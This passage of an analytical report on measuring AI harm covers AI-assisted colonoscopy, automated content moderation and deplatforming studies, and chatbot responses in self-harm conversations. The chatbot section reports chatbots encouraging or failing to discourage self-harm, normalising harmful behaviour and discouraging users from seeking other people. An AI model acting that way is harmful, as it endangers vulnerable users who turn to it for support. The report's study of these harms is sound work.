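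Harm could also increase while the detection rate stays level. This could happen if AI helps doctors find more tiny adenomas, but doctors working without it miss larger ones, leading to more cancers later. AI also leads doctors to remove 11% to 39% more polyps that were never going to become cancer, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, and each removal carries some risk. According to the same review, no randomised trial has yet shown that AI in colonoscopy reduces cancer or deaths from it.

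### Studies that could settle it

A better trial would randomise endoscopists as well as patients. Half would get AI immediately and half would wait. The first group would work without AI on randomly chosen days, and researchers would compare their detection rates on those days with the waiting group's over the same weeks. A suspended screening programme or a long waiting list would then affect both groups.

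The trial would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. Detecting a 2-point fall would require about 7,800. Both numbers would have to be higher in practice, because results from the same doctor tend to be alike.

Budzyń and colleagues call for crossover trials, in which one group of doctors uses AI first and the groups later swap. This would show whether the effect appears again in the second group. The comparison is cleanest before the swap, because doctors who have used AI can't go back to never having used it. After the swap, researchers could measure the first group's detection on their first day without AI and again several weeks later. A quick recovery would suggest that the doctors had stopped paying attention, while a lasting deficit would suggest that they had lost skill.

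Radiologists can also read the same images more than once, so that a change in patients can't explain a change in results. In *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance*, three radiologists reported 980 chest scans before they had AI. They reread the scans without AI after using it for about 26 months, and again after three months without it. The conditions differed somewhat, because the original readings were for patients awaiting a diagnosis and the later ones used the images alone. The study measured the share of scans with at least one reported nodule, which false alarms can also raise.

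Hospitals can collect some of this evidence themselves. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice without it. The audit has to begin before the hospital introduces AI. A Polish centre that started auditing afterwards might have seen detection rates of about 22.4% without AI and 25.3% with it, and concluded that the AI was helping.

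## Following harm that moves or changes form: content moderation

Social media companies use AI to find posts that break their rules, such as threats, harassment and graphic violence. The net harm of this moderation is hard to measure because deleting the wrong post also does harm, and because people who lose their audience on one site can look for an audience on another.

### How automated moderation works

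A program called a classifier gives each post a score for how likely it is to break a rule. The company sets a threshold, and the system acts on posts that score above it by deleting them, showing them to fewer people or sending them to a human reviewer. The system can err by leaving a harmful post up or by removing a lawful post that breaks no rule. Moving the threshold makes one error less common and the other more common.

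Suppose people publish a million posts, 3,000 of which are harmful (all of these figures are invented).

| Removal threshold | Harmful posts removed | Harmful posts left up | Lawful posts removed | Share of removals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 600 | 2,400 | 60 | 91% |
| 0.7 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2,400 | 600 | 9,600 | 20% |

At the lowest threshold, the program misjudges fewer than 1% of lawful posts. But lawful posts are so much more common than harmful ones that they make up 80% of what it removes.

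Real classifiers have the same problem. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022 and estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful. No threshold on any classifier caught most of the hate without also flagging many acceptable tweets. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which gave a yes-or-no answer instead of a score, had the same weakness. Many of the errors were crude or aggressive tweets that didn't attack a protected group.

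The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful ones were in the top-scoring 3.2%. In a million tweets, that group would contain 32,000 tweets, about 1,450 of them hateful. If a platform deleted the whole group, about 95% of the deletions would be mistakes, but human reviewers could find about half of the hateful tweets by reading only that group.

### Why the two errors don't add up

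To calculate net harm, an analyst has to decide how many wrongly removed posts are as bad as one harmful post left up. In the example, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 removes 900 more harmful posts and 1,440 more lawful ones, or 1.6 lawful posts for each harmful one. Lowering it again to 0.5 removes 9 lawful posts for each additional harmful one. Two people who agree about how well the program works can therefore disagree about the threshold. Someone who thinks a harmful post left up is five times as bad as a wrongful removal should choose 0.7, while someone who thinks it is 20 times as bad should choose 0.5.

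A single exchange rate is also too crude. A death threat is far worse than an insult, and losing a joke matters less than losing a warning about a violent ex-partner. Wrongful removals may also fall mainly on particular groups. EFF (2025), a digital rights organisation, welcomed Meta's admission that its automated systems made mistakes and pointed to reports that some of these had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. (A later section covers how to weigh one group's harm against another's.)

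### What the published measures count

Platforms publish several measures of moderation, and each can improve while harm increases.

| Measure | Calculation | How it can improve while harm increases |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | Number of posts taken down | People post more harmful content |
| Error rate on appeal | Restored posts ÷ appealed removals | People with good cases stop appealing |
| Precision | Correct removals ÷ all removals | The company removes only the most obvious cases |
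| Prevalence | Views of rule-breaking content ÷ all views | The company loosens its rules |

Removal counts are the least informative measure. Twitter reported that hate speech was among the categories it acted on most in the second half of 2021. Yet when Tonneau and colleagues checked their sample of 2022 tweets five months later, only 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone, hardly more than for other tweets. Violent hate was no more likely to disappear than other hate.

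The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish error rates for their automated moderation. A company that calculates these rates from successful appeals will count some wrongful removals, but it will miss those where the user didn't know they could appeal or didn't bother. It will also miss harmful posts that were left up.

*Prevalence* is the closest of these measures to net harm because it counts what people saw. Companies estimate it by labelling the content in a sample of views. A prevalence of 0.07% means that 7 in every 10,000 views were of rule-breaking content. YouTube's *violative view rate* is the same kind of measure for video. Both measures weight a harmful post by how often it is viewed, so a post that nobody sees adds nothing.

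To estimate net harm from prevalence, an analyst would also need a counterfactual baseline and the total number of views. That estimate would still leave out wrongful removals and harm on other sites.

### Meta's cutback

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would reduce automated enforcement. It would still search for illegal and high-severity content but rely more on users' reports for less serious violations. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company switched off systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others, and sometimes required several layers of review before removing a post.

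Meta estimated that 10–20% of its removals in December 2024 were mistakes, excluding action against large spam attacks. By the end of March 2025, it had halved the number of mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) later gave the reduction as more than 75%.

Much of that improvement probably came from removing less content. Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* cites Meta's transparency reports, which show that automated removals of harmful content fell from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after. Halving removals halves the number of mistaken removals even if accuracy stays the same. If the share of removals that were mistaken also fell from 15% to 9%, the number of mistakes would fall by 70%.

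The 9% is realistic. In Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), covering the first half of 2026, precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram worldwide. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) stated that the company had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people posted that quarter. The number of wrongful removals may still be large, since 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million.

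However, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% of views in the first quarter of 2025, or about one more view in every 10,000. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose more and is now about three times what it was before the cutback.

| Quarter | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation of the latest change |
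|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers label the samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

(The fourth-quarter figure for 2025 and its explanation come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).)

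### Did the cutback cause the increase?

Meta's changes to reduce moderation mistakes probably caused at least part of the increase in violent content in early 2025. Meta itself attributed the second-quarter increase to those changes and then took steps to reverse it. A company has little reason to invent an explanation that faults its own decisions.

The later increases are much weaker evidence. Wars and attacks produce graphic videos regardless of a company's thresholds. Meta has also changed how it measures prevalence, and relabelling alone can change the figure. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024), better training of labellers had already raised the measured prevalence of violent content. Nobody outside Meta can tell how much of the rise to 0.19–0.20% came from labelling.

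*Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking* (Ortutay, 2025) reported that Meta was loosening its hate speech rules at the same time. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 views were of hateful content under the old rules. After the change, 14 in every 10,000 views are of the same kind of content, but the new rules permit 5 of them. Measured prevalence falls from 10 to 9 per 10,000, while people see 40% more of what the company used to prohibit. Meta's statement that the prevalence of hate speech was stable in 2025 is therefore compatible with a substantial increase in content that the old rules prohibited.

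A murder threat and a mild insult also count equally towards prevalence, so content could get worse while the figure stays stable. Meta reported its early progress in reducing mistakes for the United States alone, but it gives a single prevalence figure for all of Facebook. A large increase in prevalence in the United States would look small in that average.

Outside researchers have tried to fill these gaps. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before the change and the six months after it. The table uses the counts that Ynet reports.

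| Type of comment | Before | After | Change in number | Change per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 4.2 times as many | +66% |
| Targeted hate | 6,900 | More than 30,000 | 4.3 times as many | +71% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 2.5 times as many | No change |
| All comments | 2.2 million | 5.6 million | 2.5 times as many | |

The headlines used the change in the number of threats, which is what matters to a politician who receives them. But much of that change came from growth in comments of every kind. Meta had also started recommending more political content, a separate decision from reducing enforcement.

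The change per comment is better evidence about enforcement, but it doesn't fit the cutback very well. Meta said it would cut back enforcement against less serious violations, so bullying should have risen most, but it didn't rise. Threats presumably count as serious, yet they became more common. The political climate may explain some of this, since the study compares the months around an election with the first months of a new administration. The rise in hate fits the looser rules better. Language models classified the comments with about 79% accuracy, so the counts are rough.

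JNS reports a similar count by the Anti-Defamation League, in which antisemitic comments aimed at 30 Jewish members of Congress rose from 6.5 to 29.9 a day. (JNS calls this a 500% increase, but it is 360%.) The growth in political comments could explain part of that rise too.

The OECD's incident monitor lists Meta's cutback in AI moderation as an AI incident, although the alleged harm came from using less AI. The AI-generated explanation in the OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Rollback Leads to Surge in Online Abuse* (2026) treats a campaign group's report as evidence of a causal link, but the report's before-and-after comparison can't establish one. Meta could test the link by keeping the old moderation thresholds for a random sample of users and comparing what they see with what other users see.

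### Language models and human reviewers

Meta is now replacing older classifiers with language models. In 2025 it reported that these models were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas. In a later test, they detected accounts impersonating celebrities better than both Meta's existing automation and its human reviewers. Meta also credits language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026.

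That last result would be a fall of about 30%, but Meta had announced that AI would also help to measure prevalence in its next reports. If the models that remove posts and the models that label the sample miss the same violations, measured prevalence will fall further than real exposure. Human labellers could check this by reviewing a random part of the sample without seeing the AI's labels.

These results are consistent with GPT-5.1's poor performance on tweets. Meta trained its models on its own rules, whereas Tonneau and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 no examples. Detecting a fake celebrity is also a clearer task than deciding whether a tweet is hateful, on which the human labellers agreed only moderately. Newer models may do better, but they can't match every labeller's judgment when the labellers disagree.

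Tonneau and colleagues argue for using AI to choose what people review. They simulated a system in which moderators start with the tweets that score highest for hate and early engagement. With the number of moderators that X reported in 2023, the system would have prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. Preventing 80% of that engagement in English would have cost about 1.3% of X's annual revenue.

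A calculation of net harm should also include the harm to human moderators. They have spent their days looking at disturbing posts, and the psychological toll has drawn criticism for years. Automating this work removes some of that harm, which belongs in R, the harm of the activity the AI replaces.

However, the remaining work could get worse. Meta uses language models to remove posts from the review queue when they are very likely to be harmless. Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 posts a day, 100 of them disturbing, and the AI removes half of the queue, all of it harmless. If the reviewer still sees 1,000 posts a day from the shortened queue, 200 of them will be disturbing. Total exposure among reviewers falls only if the AI also handles some of the disturbing material. To measure total exposure, a company would have to record how many disturbing posts each reviewer sees and how many reviewers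 it employs.

### Where banned communities go

Removing a whole community is a stronger measure than deleting posts, and it lets researchers see whether the harm moves. In 2015 Reddit banned several forums, including r/fatpeoplehate, with more than 150,000 subscribers, and the racist forum r/CoonTown, with more than 20,000. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) built lists of hate terms typical of these two forums and compared the forums' users with similar Reddit users before and after the ban.

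More of the banned forums' users stopped posting on Reddit than expected. Those who stayed used at least 80% less hate speech, and the forums they moved to showed no significant increase. The harm therefore didn't just move to another part of Reddit. But the data covered only Reddit, and the researchers acknowledged that the ban might have sent the behaviour to other sites. The BBC's *Reddit troll ban helped cut hateful speech* quotes them as saying that the ban "likely did not make the internet safer or less hateful".

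The 80% also combines the loss of posts in the banned forums with any change in how people behave elsewhere. Suppose someone posts 90 slurs a month in one forum and 10 elsewhere on Reddit. If Reddit bans that forum and the person goes on as before everywhere else, their total falls by 90%.

Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, avoided this problem in a study of a much larger ban. In June 2020 Reddit closed about 2,000 forums without suspending their users. They identified about 189,000 people who had commented in the larger forums and looked only at what those people wrote elsewhere. Their use of slurs there fell by about 20%, even compared with other people in the same discussions. The most active users wrote 10% more comments on the rest of Reddit, so they did shift some of their activity, but towards less hateful discussion. This is good evidence that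 the ban changed behaviour, though the effect is much smaller than 80%.

The results are less favourable when a community moves as a whole. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) followed r/The_Donald and r/Incels, whose members set up their own websites after Reddit restricted them. Both communities became less active and attracted fewer newcomers, but signs of toxicity and radicalisation increased among users who moved from r/The_Donald.

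Those two changes push total harm in opposite directions. If a community writes 60% fewer posts and each is on average 50% more toxic (invented figures), total toxicity falls by 40%. The outcome could still be bad if the remaining members are more likely to commit violence, a risk that total toxicity doesn't measure.

Closing an entire platform may achieve even less. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with the American far right. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024), summarizing earlier research, reports that this did not reduce Parler users' overall activity on fringe platforms. In the net harm identity, M cancelled the gain. *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) found that existing users became less toxic after Parler later adopted stricter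 rules of its own, although they shared more links to questionable sources and some people left for Rumble, Gab and Telegram.

Bans on individuals have a better record. The 2024 study itself found that banning influencers reduced the attention they received across the internet, not just on the site that banned them. An influencer depends on a large audience, and most of that audience doesn't follow them to a smaller site.

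Moving to another platform can also change the kind of harm. On a mainstream site, abusive users can reach the people they want to abuse. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023), a comparison of Twitter users on the fringe network Gettr, suggests that this access to opponents may be part of Twitter's appeal to the far right. Gettr has fewer opponents to harass, but banned users depend entirely on such networks, where radical ideas may meet less resistance. A ban could therefore reduce harassment and increase radicalisation, and these two harms, like the two kinds of classifier error, have no common unit.

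After a ban, some users move to less public services such as Telegram, where researchers can't easily follow them. Measured harm then falls partly because researchers no longer see all of it. A better study would recruit people before a ban and, with their consent, record what they do on every platform afterwards. The most extreme users, however, would be the least likely to agree.

### When platforms hide posts

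Platforms can also hide a post without telling its author. This gives people less reason to leave, but it may not change how they behave. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) describes two randomised trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users. In the 2022 trial, the filter hid comments only after somebody reported them, and views of offensive comments fell by 12%. In the trial that began in November 2023, software scored posts as soon as people wrote them, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%.

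Neither trial found a significant change in how often people visited, how much they read or wrote, or how much offensive content they posted. Grüning and Katsaros conclude that the 2022 result wasn't due to a weak filter, because the much stronger one made no difference either.

The absolute numbers make this less convincing. In the later trial, users without the filter saw an average of 0.085 offensive posts in 60 days, so a 95% reduction meant about one fewer post for every 12 people. Users with the filter also saw about one fewer offensive comment for every 6 people. The 12% reduction in the earlier trial meant one fewer comment for every 3 or 4 people in 30 days. The trials defined "offensive" differently, and the earlier one included only people who had visited a discussion with such a comment. The trials show that filtering is safe for Nextdoor's business, but not how people would react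 on a site where they see abuse every day.

Users did react in an experiment on more toxic material. George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues reduced the toxic content that social media users saw, and the users became less engaged and less likely to post toxic content themselves (cited in Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024, *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*). According to Di Lizia and Shevchenko, the users also shifted some of their time to other platforms, so part of their exposure to toxic content may have moved there.

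Telling people that their comment was removed may matter too. Grüning and Katsaros discuss earlier research on Facebook, which found that people whose comments the platform removed broke the rules less often afterwards, while hiding comments had no significant effect. The platform notified people only when it removed a comment.

### Violence offline

The most serious harms of hateful posts may happen offline, where platform metrics would not detect them. The best-known evidence comes from Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which the EU's Digital Services Act has since largely replaced. From January 2018, the law allowed fines of up to €50 million for large platforms that failed to remove hateful posts promptly. Platforms responded with human reviewers as well as software, so the law's effects reflect moderation in general, not AI alone.

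Jiménez Durán and colleagues compared German municipalities by the number of Facebook followers per head of the far-right party AfD. If hateful posts lead to violence, the law should have reduced attacks on refugees most where people had been seeing more of those posts. Municipalities with one standard deviation more followers per head had 1% fewer anti-refugee incidents after the law. The effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person, and surveys found no improvement in social media users' attitudes to refugees. This suggests that the law made attacks harder to organise without making users less hostile.

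The researchers also compared Germany with a weighted combination of other countries and estimated that the law prevented about 250 hate crimes of all kinds a year. Their data contain 10,080 anti-refugee incidents between 2016 and 2020, or about 2,000 a year, so the 1% estimate from comparing municipalities amounts to only about 20 a year. The larger figure includes other hate crimes, and comparing municipalities can't detect a fall that happens everywhere at once. But the smaller estimate is more convincing, because a comparison between countries also picks up anything else that changed in Germany, such as how police recorded hate crimes.

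It is also unclear how much the law changed what appeared online. Tweets about refugees by the most toxic quarter of users became 19% less toxic, but the data included only tweets that were still online, so this figure combines removals with changes in what people wrote. Tonneau and colleagues found that by 2022 Twitter was removing German hate speech no more often than hate speech in languages not covered by such a law. The law may have discouraged people from posting, or platforms may have made less effort once they realised that regulators mostly fined them for failures in reporting and procedure.

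Jiménez Durán and colleagues estimate that the law increased the number of people using the moderated platforms by 8.1%, perhaps because those platforms became more pleasant. A study of only the users who left would miss this increase.

None of these figures includes lawful posts that platforms removed to avoid a fine. Alkiviadou (2025) argues in *Moderating Hate or Moderating Rights?* that such laws endanger free expression by handing decisions about speech to private companies. Two of the NetzDG researchers, Schwarz and Jiménez-Durán, found no significant decline in political discussion on Twitter in *Moderating Without Censuring*, but they cite other work finding that removing toxic posts can distort online debate as much as removing entire topics would. Müller and Schwarz (2025) suggest in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* that language models could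 soften hateful posts instead of deleting them. This might preserve more of the debate, though readers would see words the author didn't write.

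## Estimating with missing data: chatbots and self-harm

Facebook publishes how often people see rule-breaking posts, but chatbot companies publish much less about conversations on suicide and self-harm. There is also no benchmark for how often friends, search engines or crisis lines respond badly to the same people. Mengesha and colleagues designed a way to estimate trends from data this poor and tried it on this problem. Their method can indicate whether these conversations are getting safer, but not whether chatbots increase or reduce self-harm.

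### The monitoring question

The analyst starts with a *monitoring question*, which specifies exactly what to count. It has four parts, shown here with the researchers' choices for chatbots:

- The subject is conversations between people in the US and chatbots.
- The opportunity for harm arises when the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm.
- The risk event is a chatbot encouraging these or failing to discourage them.
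- The period is a calendar year, with 2024 compared to 2025.

A question about teenage deaths would be closer to what people worry about, but very few recorded cases would be available to answer it.

The analyst then estimates the exposure and the harm in each period, using the best evidence available.

| Tier | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | A direct count from an authoritative source, such as federal crash reports |
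| 2 | An estimate that combines several partial sources, or *proxies* |
| 3 | A plausible range from experts |
| 4 | None good enough, so the analyst abstains |

Analysts should abstain if the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100. For example, Mengesha and colleagues declined to classify wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition. Campaigners had documented about two cases a year, federal agencies had run about 60,000 searches over several years, and nobody keeps a full count of searches by state and local police. Depending on which number between those two an analyst guessed, the trend could rise or fall.

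If the evidence is good enough, the analyst divides harm by exposure and puts the two trends into one of four categories.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

These categories describe directions, not amounts. Total harm can grow in a "mitigating" field if exposure rises faster than harm per exposure falls.

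### From weekly users to undesired responses

ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. About 18% were in the US. To include users of other chatbots, the researchers divided the number of American ChatGPT users by ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic, which fell from about 75% to 60%. For January 2024, this gives 140 × 0.18 ÷ 0.75, or about 34 million American chatbot users a week. The estimate for December 2025 is about 243 million.

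OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, 51,000 Americans a week would have had such conversations at the start of 2024 and 365,000 at the end of 2025. Adding up the weeks gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

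The researchers also used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often chatbots gave an undesired response. They assumed a rate of 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September (after the release of GPT-5), and 8% from October (after an update).

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with an undesired response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
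| Share with an undesired response | 60% | 33% | Down by 44% |

Exposure rose and harm per exposure fell, so the category is "mitigating".

The monthly figures changed a lot during 2025, which can't be seen in the yearly totals. The table gives rough monthly figures, calculated by linear interpolation between the published user numbers.

| Month | US chatbot users per week | Conversations seeking support | Undesired responses |
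|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 34 million | 220,000 | 130,000 |
| July 2025 | 160 million | 1.0 million | 620,000 |
| August 2025 | 180 million | 1.2 million | 230,000 |
| December 2025 | 243 million | 1.6 million | 130,000 |

On these assumptions, undesired responses fell by about 80% between July and December, returning to their January 2024 level even though seven times as many people were using chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier can't detect a reversal like this within a period.

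### How reliable is the estimate?

The "conversations" are user-weeks. Someone who discusses suicide with a chatbot ten times in one week counts once, and someone who does so at least once a week for a year counts 52 times.

The 0.15% is also uncertain. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can change the result a lot, and that its detection system unavoidably produces some false alarms. If the system wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of all other users, those mistakes would account for two thirds of the 0.15%. The researchers also applied this figure to 2024 and to every other chatbot, although Character.AI, which is popular with teenagers, may be very different from ChatGPT.

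However, these errors don't affect the trend in harm per exposure. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesired responses, so a mistake in the number of users or in the 0.15% cancels out when they divide harm by exposure.

The shares of undesired responses matter more and are the least reliable input. OpenAI chose test cases that were likely to produce bad responses, and it says the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic", so the real totals could be far below 2.4 million and 4 million. If real conversations went wrong a tenth as often as the tests, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000, and the trend would be the same.

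The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. A fall from 60% to 8% is a reduction of 87%, but clinicians who compared the updated GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o found only 52% fewer undesired answers. If the share had fallen by 52% in August and stayed there, the figure for 2025 would be about 43% instead of 33%, which is still below 60%. OpenAI also estimated a 65% reduction in such answers in real traffic, so the share probably did fall, though all of this evidence comes from the company.

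Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then drew random values within those ranges and classified each draw. This gave probabilities of 58.6% for "mitigating", 9.8% for "escalating" and 31.6% for "unclassifiable". Repeating the process with the rounded totals puts about 82% of draws in "mitigating" and 13.5% in "escalating", with the rest too close to classify.

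The published figure is lower because the researchers subtract the probability that harm per exposure rose from the probability that it fell, which leaves about 69%. They divide only that amount between the categories and count the rest as unclassifiable. The 58.6% is therefore a cautious score, not the chance that these conversations became safer. The simulation exaggerates some of the uncertainty because it draws harm and exposure independently, although the researchers calculated one from the other. For self-driving cars, where the crash count comes from federal reports, the same procedure gives "mitigating" a score of 91%.

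### What the news databases add

Incident databases can provide a lower bound, because the true number of harms can't be below the number recorded. For self-harm involving chatbots, that bound is very low. In the AI Incident Database, the researchers found two individual cases in 2024 and six in 2025. The OECD monitor had one in 2024 and three in 2025 after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles.

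The software that searched the AI Incident Database gave a very different total for 2025, between 10,014 and 110,025. That total included entries about whole groups of users, one of them based on OpenAI's statement about how many people show signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's number measures exposure, so it can't be a lower bound on harm.

News coverage also comes in bursts. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) describes a related model that uses Google search trends to separate real increases in harm from increases in attention, and corrects for reporting delays.

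### Why this isn't net harm

An analyst can't count every undesired response as an injury, because most people who get one may come to no harm. Other conversations may save someone's life. To estimate net harm, the analyst would need to know how each kind of response changes a person's risk, compared with what they would have done without a chatbot.

Suppose an undesired response adds one suicide attempt per 100,000 conversations, and any other response prevents one per 200,000 (both figures are invented).

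| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts added by undesired responses | 24 | 40 |
| Attempts prevented by other responses | 8 | 40 |
| Net change | +16 | 0 |

Undesired responses rise by two thirds, but net harm falls to zero. If the other responses had no effect, net harm would rise from 24 to 40. The published data aren't enough to tell which is the case.

A response that follows the company's rules may not help much either. OpenAI trains its models to direct people to crisis helplines. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein et al., 2026) surveyed 202 adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. Those whose chatbot had suggested professional or crisis help were no more likely than the others to have contacted a professional, although this estimate was imprecise. Those whose chatbot had suggested turning to a friend or relative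 had twice the odds of having contacted someone they trusted.

About 75% of those surveyed found the conversations helpful often or very often, and 3% found them harmful that often. But 54% had seen a chatbot do at least one potentially dangerous thing, such as normalising harmful behaviour or discouraging them from talking to other people. Among the 21 people who had been in a psychiatric hospital in the past year, 90.5% had. Surveys like this also leave out anyone who has died.

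Varadarajan and colleagues could not tell whether AI had displaced other support for these people or provided support they would otherwise have lacked. Most were already in therapy or taking psychiatric medication, and the most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden or worry someone. For people with that reason, a chatbot could replace a difficult but useful conversation. About 16% had no other support, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Taking the chatbot away might leave them without any support.

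### Trials and studies of heavy users

Some chatbots designed for therapy seem to help. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among people with depression who used the chatbot Therabot. Symptoms often ease without treatment, so Therabot's own effect is probably smaller. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial at several universities, loneliness fell faster among students with a wellbeing app than among those without it.

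The choice of comparison also matters. Kuta et al. (2026) compared a therapy chatbot with a general one in a small trial and found no significant difference in depression or anxiety. Trials of therapy chatbots tend to exclude people in acute danger, as Varadarajan and colleagues point out, so they provide little evidence about suicide.

A trial in which people stop using chatbots comes closer to measuring the missing baseline. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became about a tenth of a standard deviation less lonely and met more people in person. Some participants asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to a chatbot.

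The trial found no significant change in mood or general wellbeing, and its participants mostly used ChatGPT for work and other practical tasks. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the trial, but by then 34% of the one-day group and 24% of the two-week group had stopped responding, which could have biased the comparison. The result suggests that chatbots displace some human contact. It does not show whether that matters for someone at risk of suicide, and an ethics committee might reasonably refuse a trial that took away such a person's only support.

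The evidence on heavy or long-term use is more worrying but harder to interpret. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained use for companionship predicted lower wellbeing. Only 439 of the 1,182 people completed the second survey, and unhappy people may be more likely to keep seeking a companion.

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports of mental health harm. About a third involved someone with a previous mental illness, and in 45% the person making the report suspected a new one. Only 23% mentioned intensive use. Because the study collected reports of harm, it can't show how common such harm is among users.

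### Court cases

Lawsuits are another source of individual cases. In one, a mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death (CBS News, *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints filed over two days in October, eight of them by states. Florida had sued in June, and a California court is handling many of the earlier private cases together.

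These are allegations rather than findings, and the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of self-harm because the complaints cover children's data, bad tax advice and AI agents as well as suicide. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asks people to reserve judgment because initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

A chat log can show how a chatbot responded to someone who later died by suicide, but it is weaker evidence that the chatbot caused the death. Roughly 50,000 people die by suicide in the US each year. If a quarter of them had used a chatbot in their last month (an invented share), there would be recent chat logs for 12,500 of these deaths, even if chatbots had no effect on suicide. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) counted 11 suicides that reports had linked to chatbots since March 2023, and warned against assuming that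 the chatbots caused them.

### Why national suicide rates can't settle it

The national suicide rate can't reliably reveal a small effect of chatbots. If each year has about 50,000 deaths, chance alone gives the difference between two years a standard deviation of √(50,000 + 50,000), or about 316. An effect would have to exceed about 620 deaths, or 1.2% of the total, to stand out at 95% confidence.

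If chatbots caused 100 additional deaths a year, the total would rise by 0.2%, less than a third of one standard deviation. A fall of 100 would be just as hard to detect. If chatbots caused 300 deaths and prevented 300 others, the total would stay the same, so even a perfect measurement of it would not reveal either effect.

The rate also changes for other reasons. According to Varadarajan and colleagues, it rose by 37% between 2000 and 2018, before ChatGPT existed. That is an average rise of 1.8% a year, or almost 900 additional deaths at the current level.

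An effect concentrated in one group would be easier to detect. In a group with 2,000 suicides a year, 100 additional deaths would be an increase of 5%, or about 1.6 standard deviations. That could be chance in a single year, but not if it continued for several. Researchers would then have to rule out everything else that had changed for that group.

### The data that would help

A better estimate would require chatbot companies and health services to release data that they hold or could collect:

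- Companies could publish the number of different people who have these conversations each month, by age and country. The 12 million user-weeks in 2025 could belong to 12 million people or to 230,000 who came back every week. Google had released no comparable figure for Gemini, the second-largest chatbot, by May 2026.
- Clinicians could grade a random sample of real conversations, using the same rules for old and new models. Companies should also publish how many relevant conversations their software misses and how many it flags by mistake.
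- OpenAI could publish how often it sends alerts through the feature described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, which notifies someone the user has chosen, and how many of those users were really in danger.
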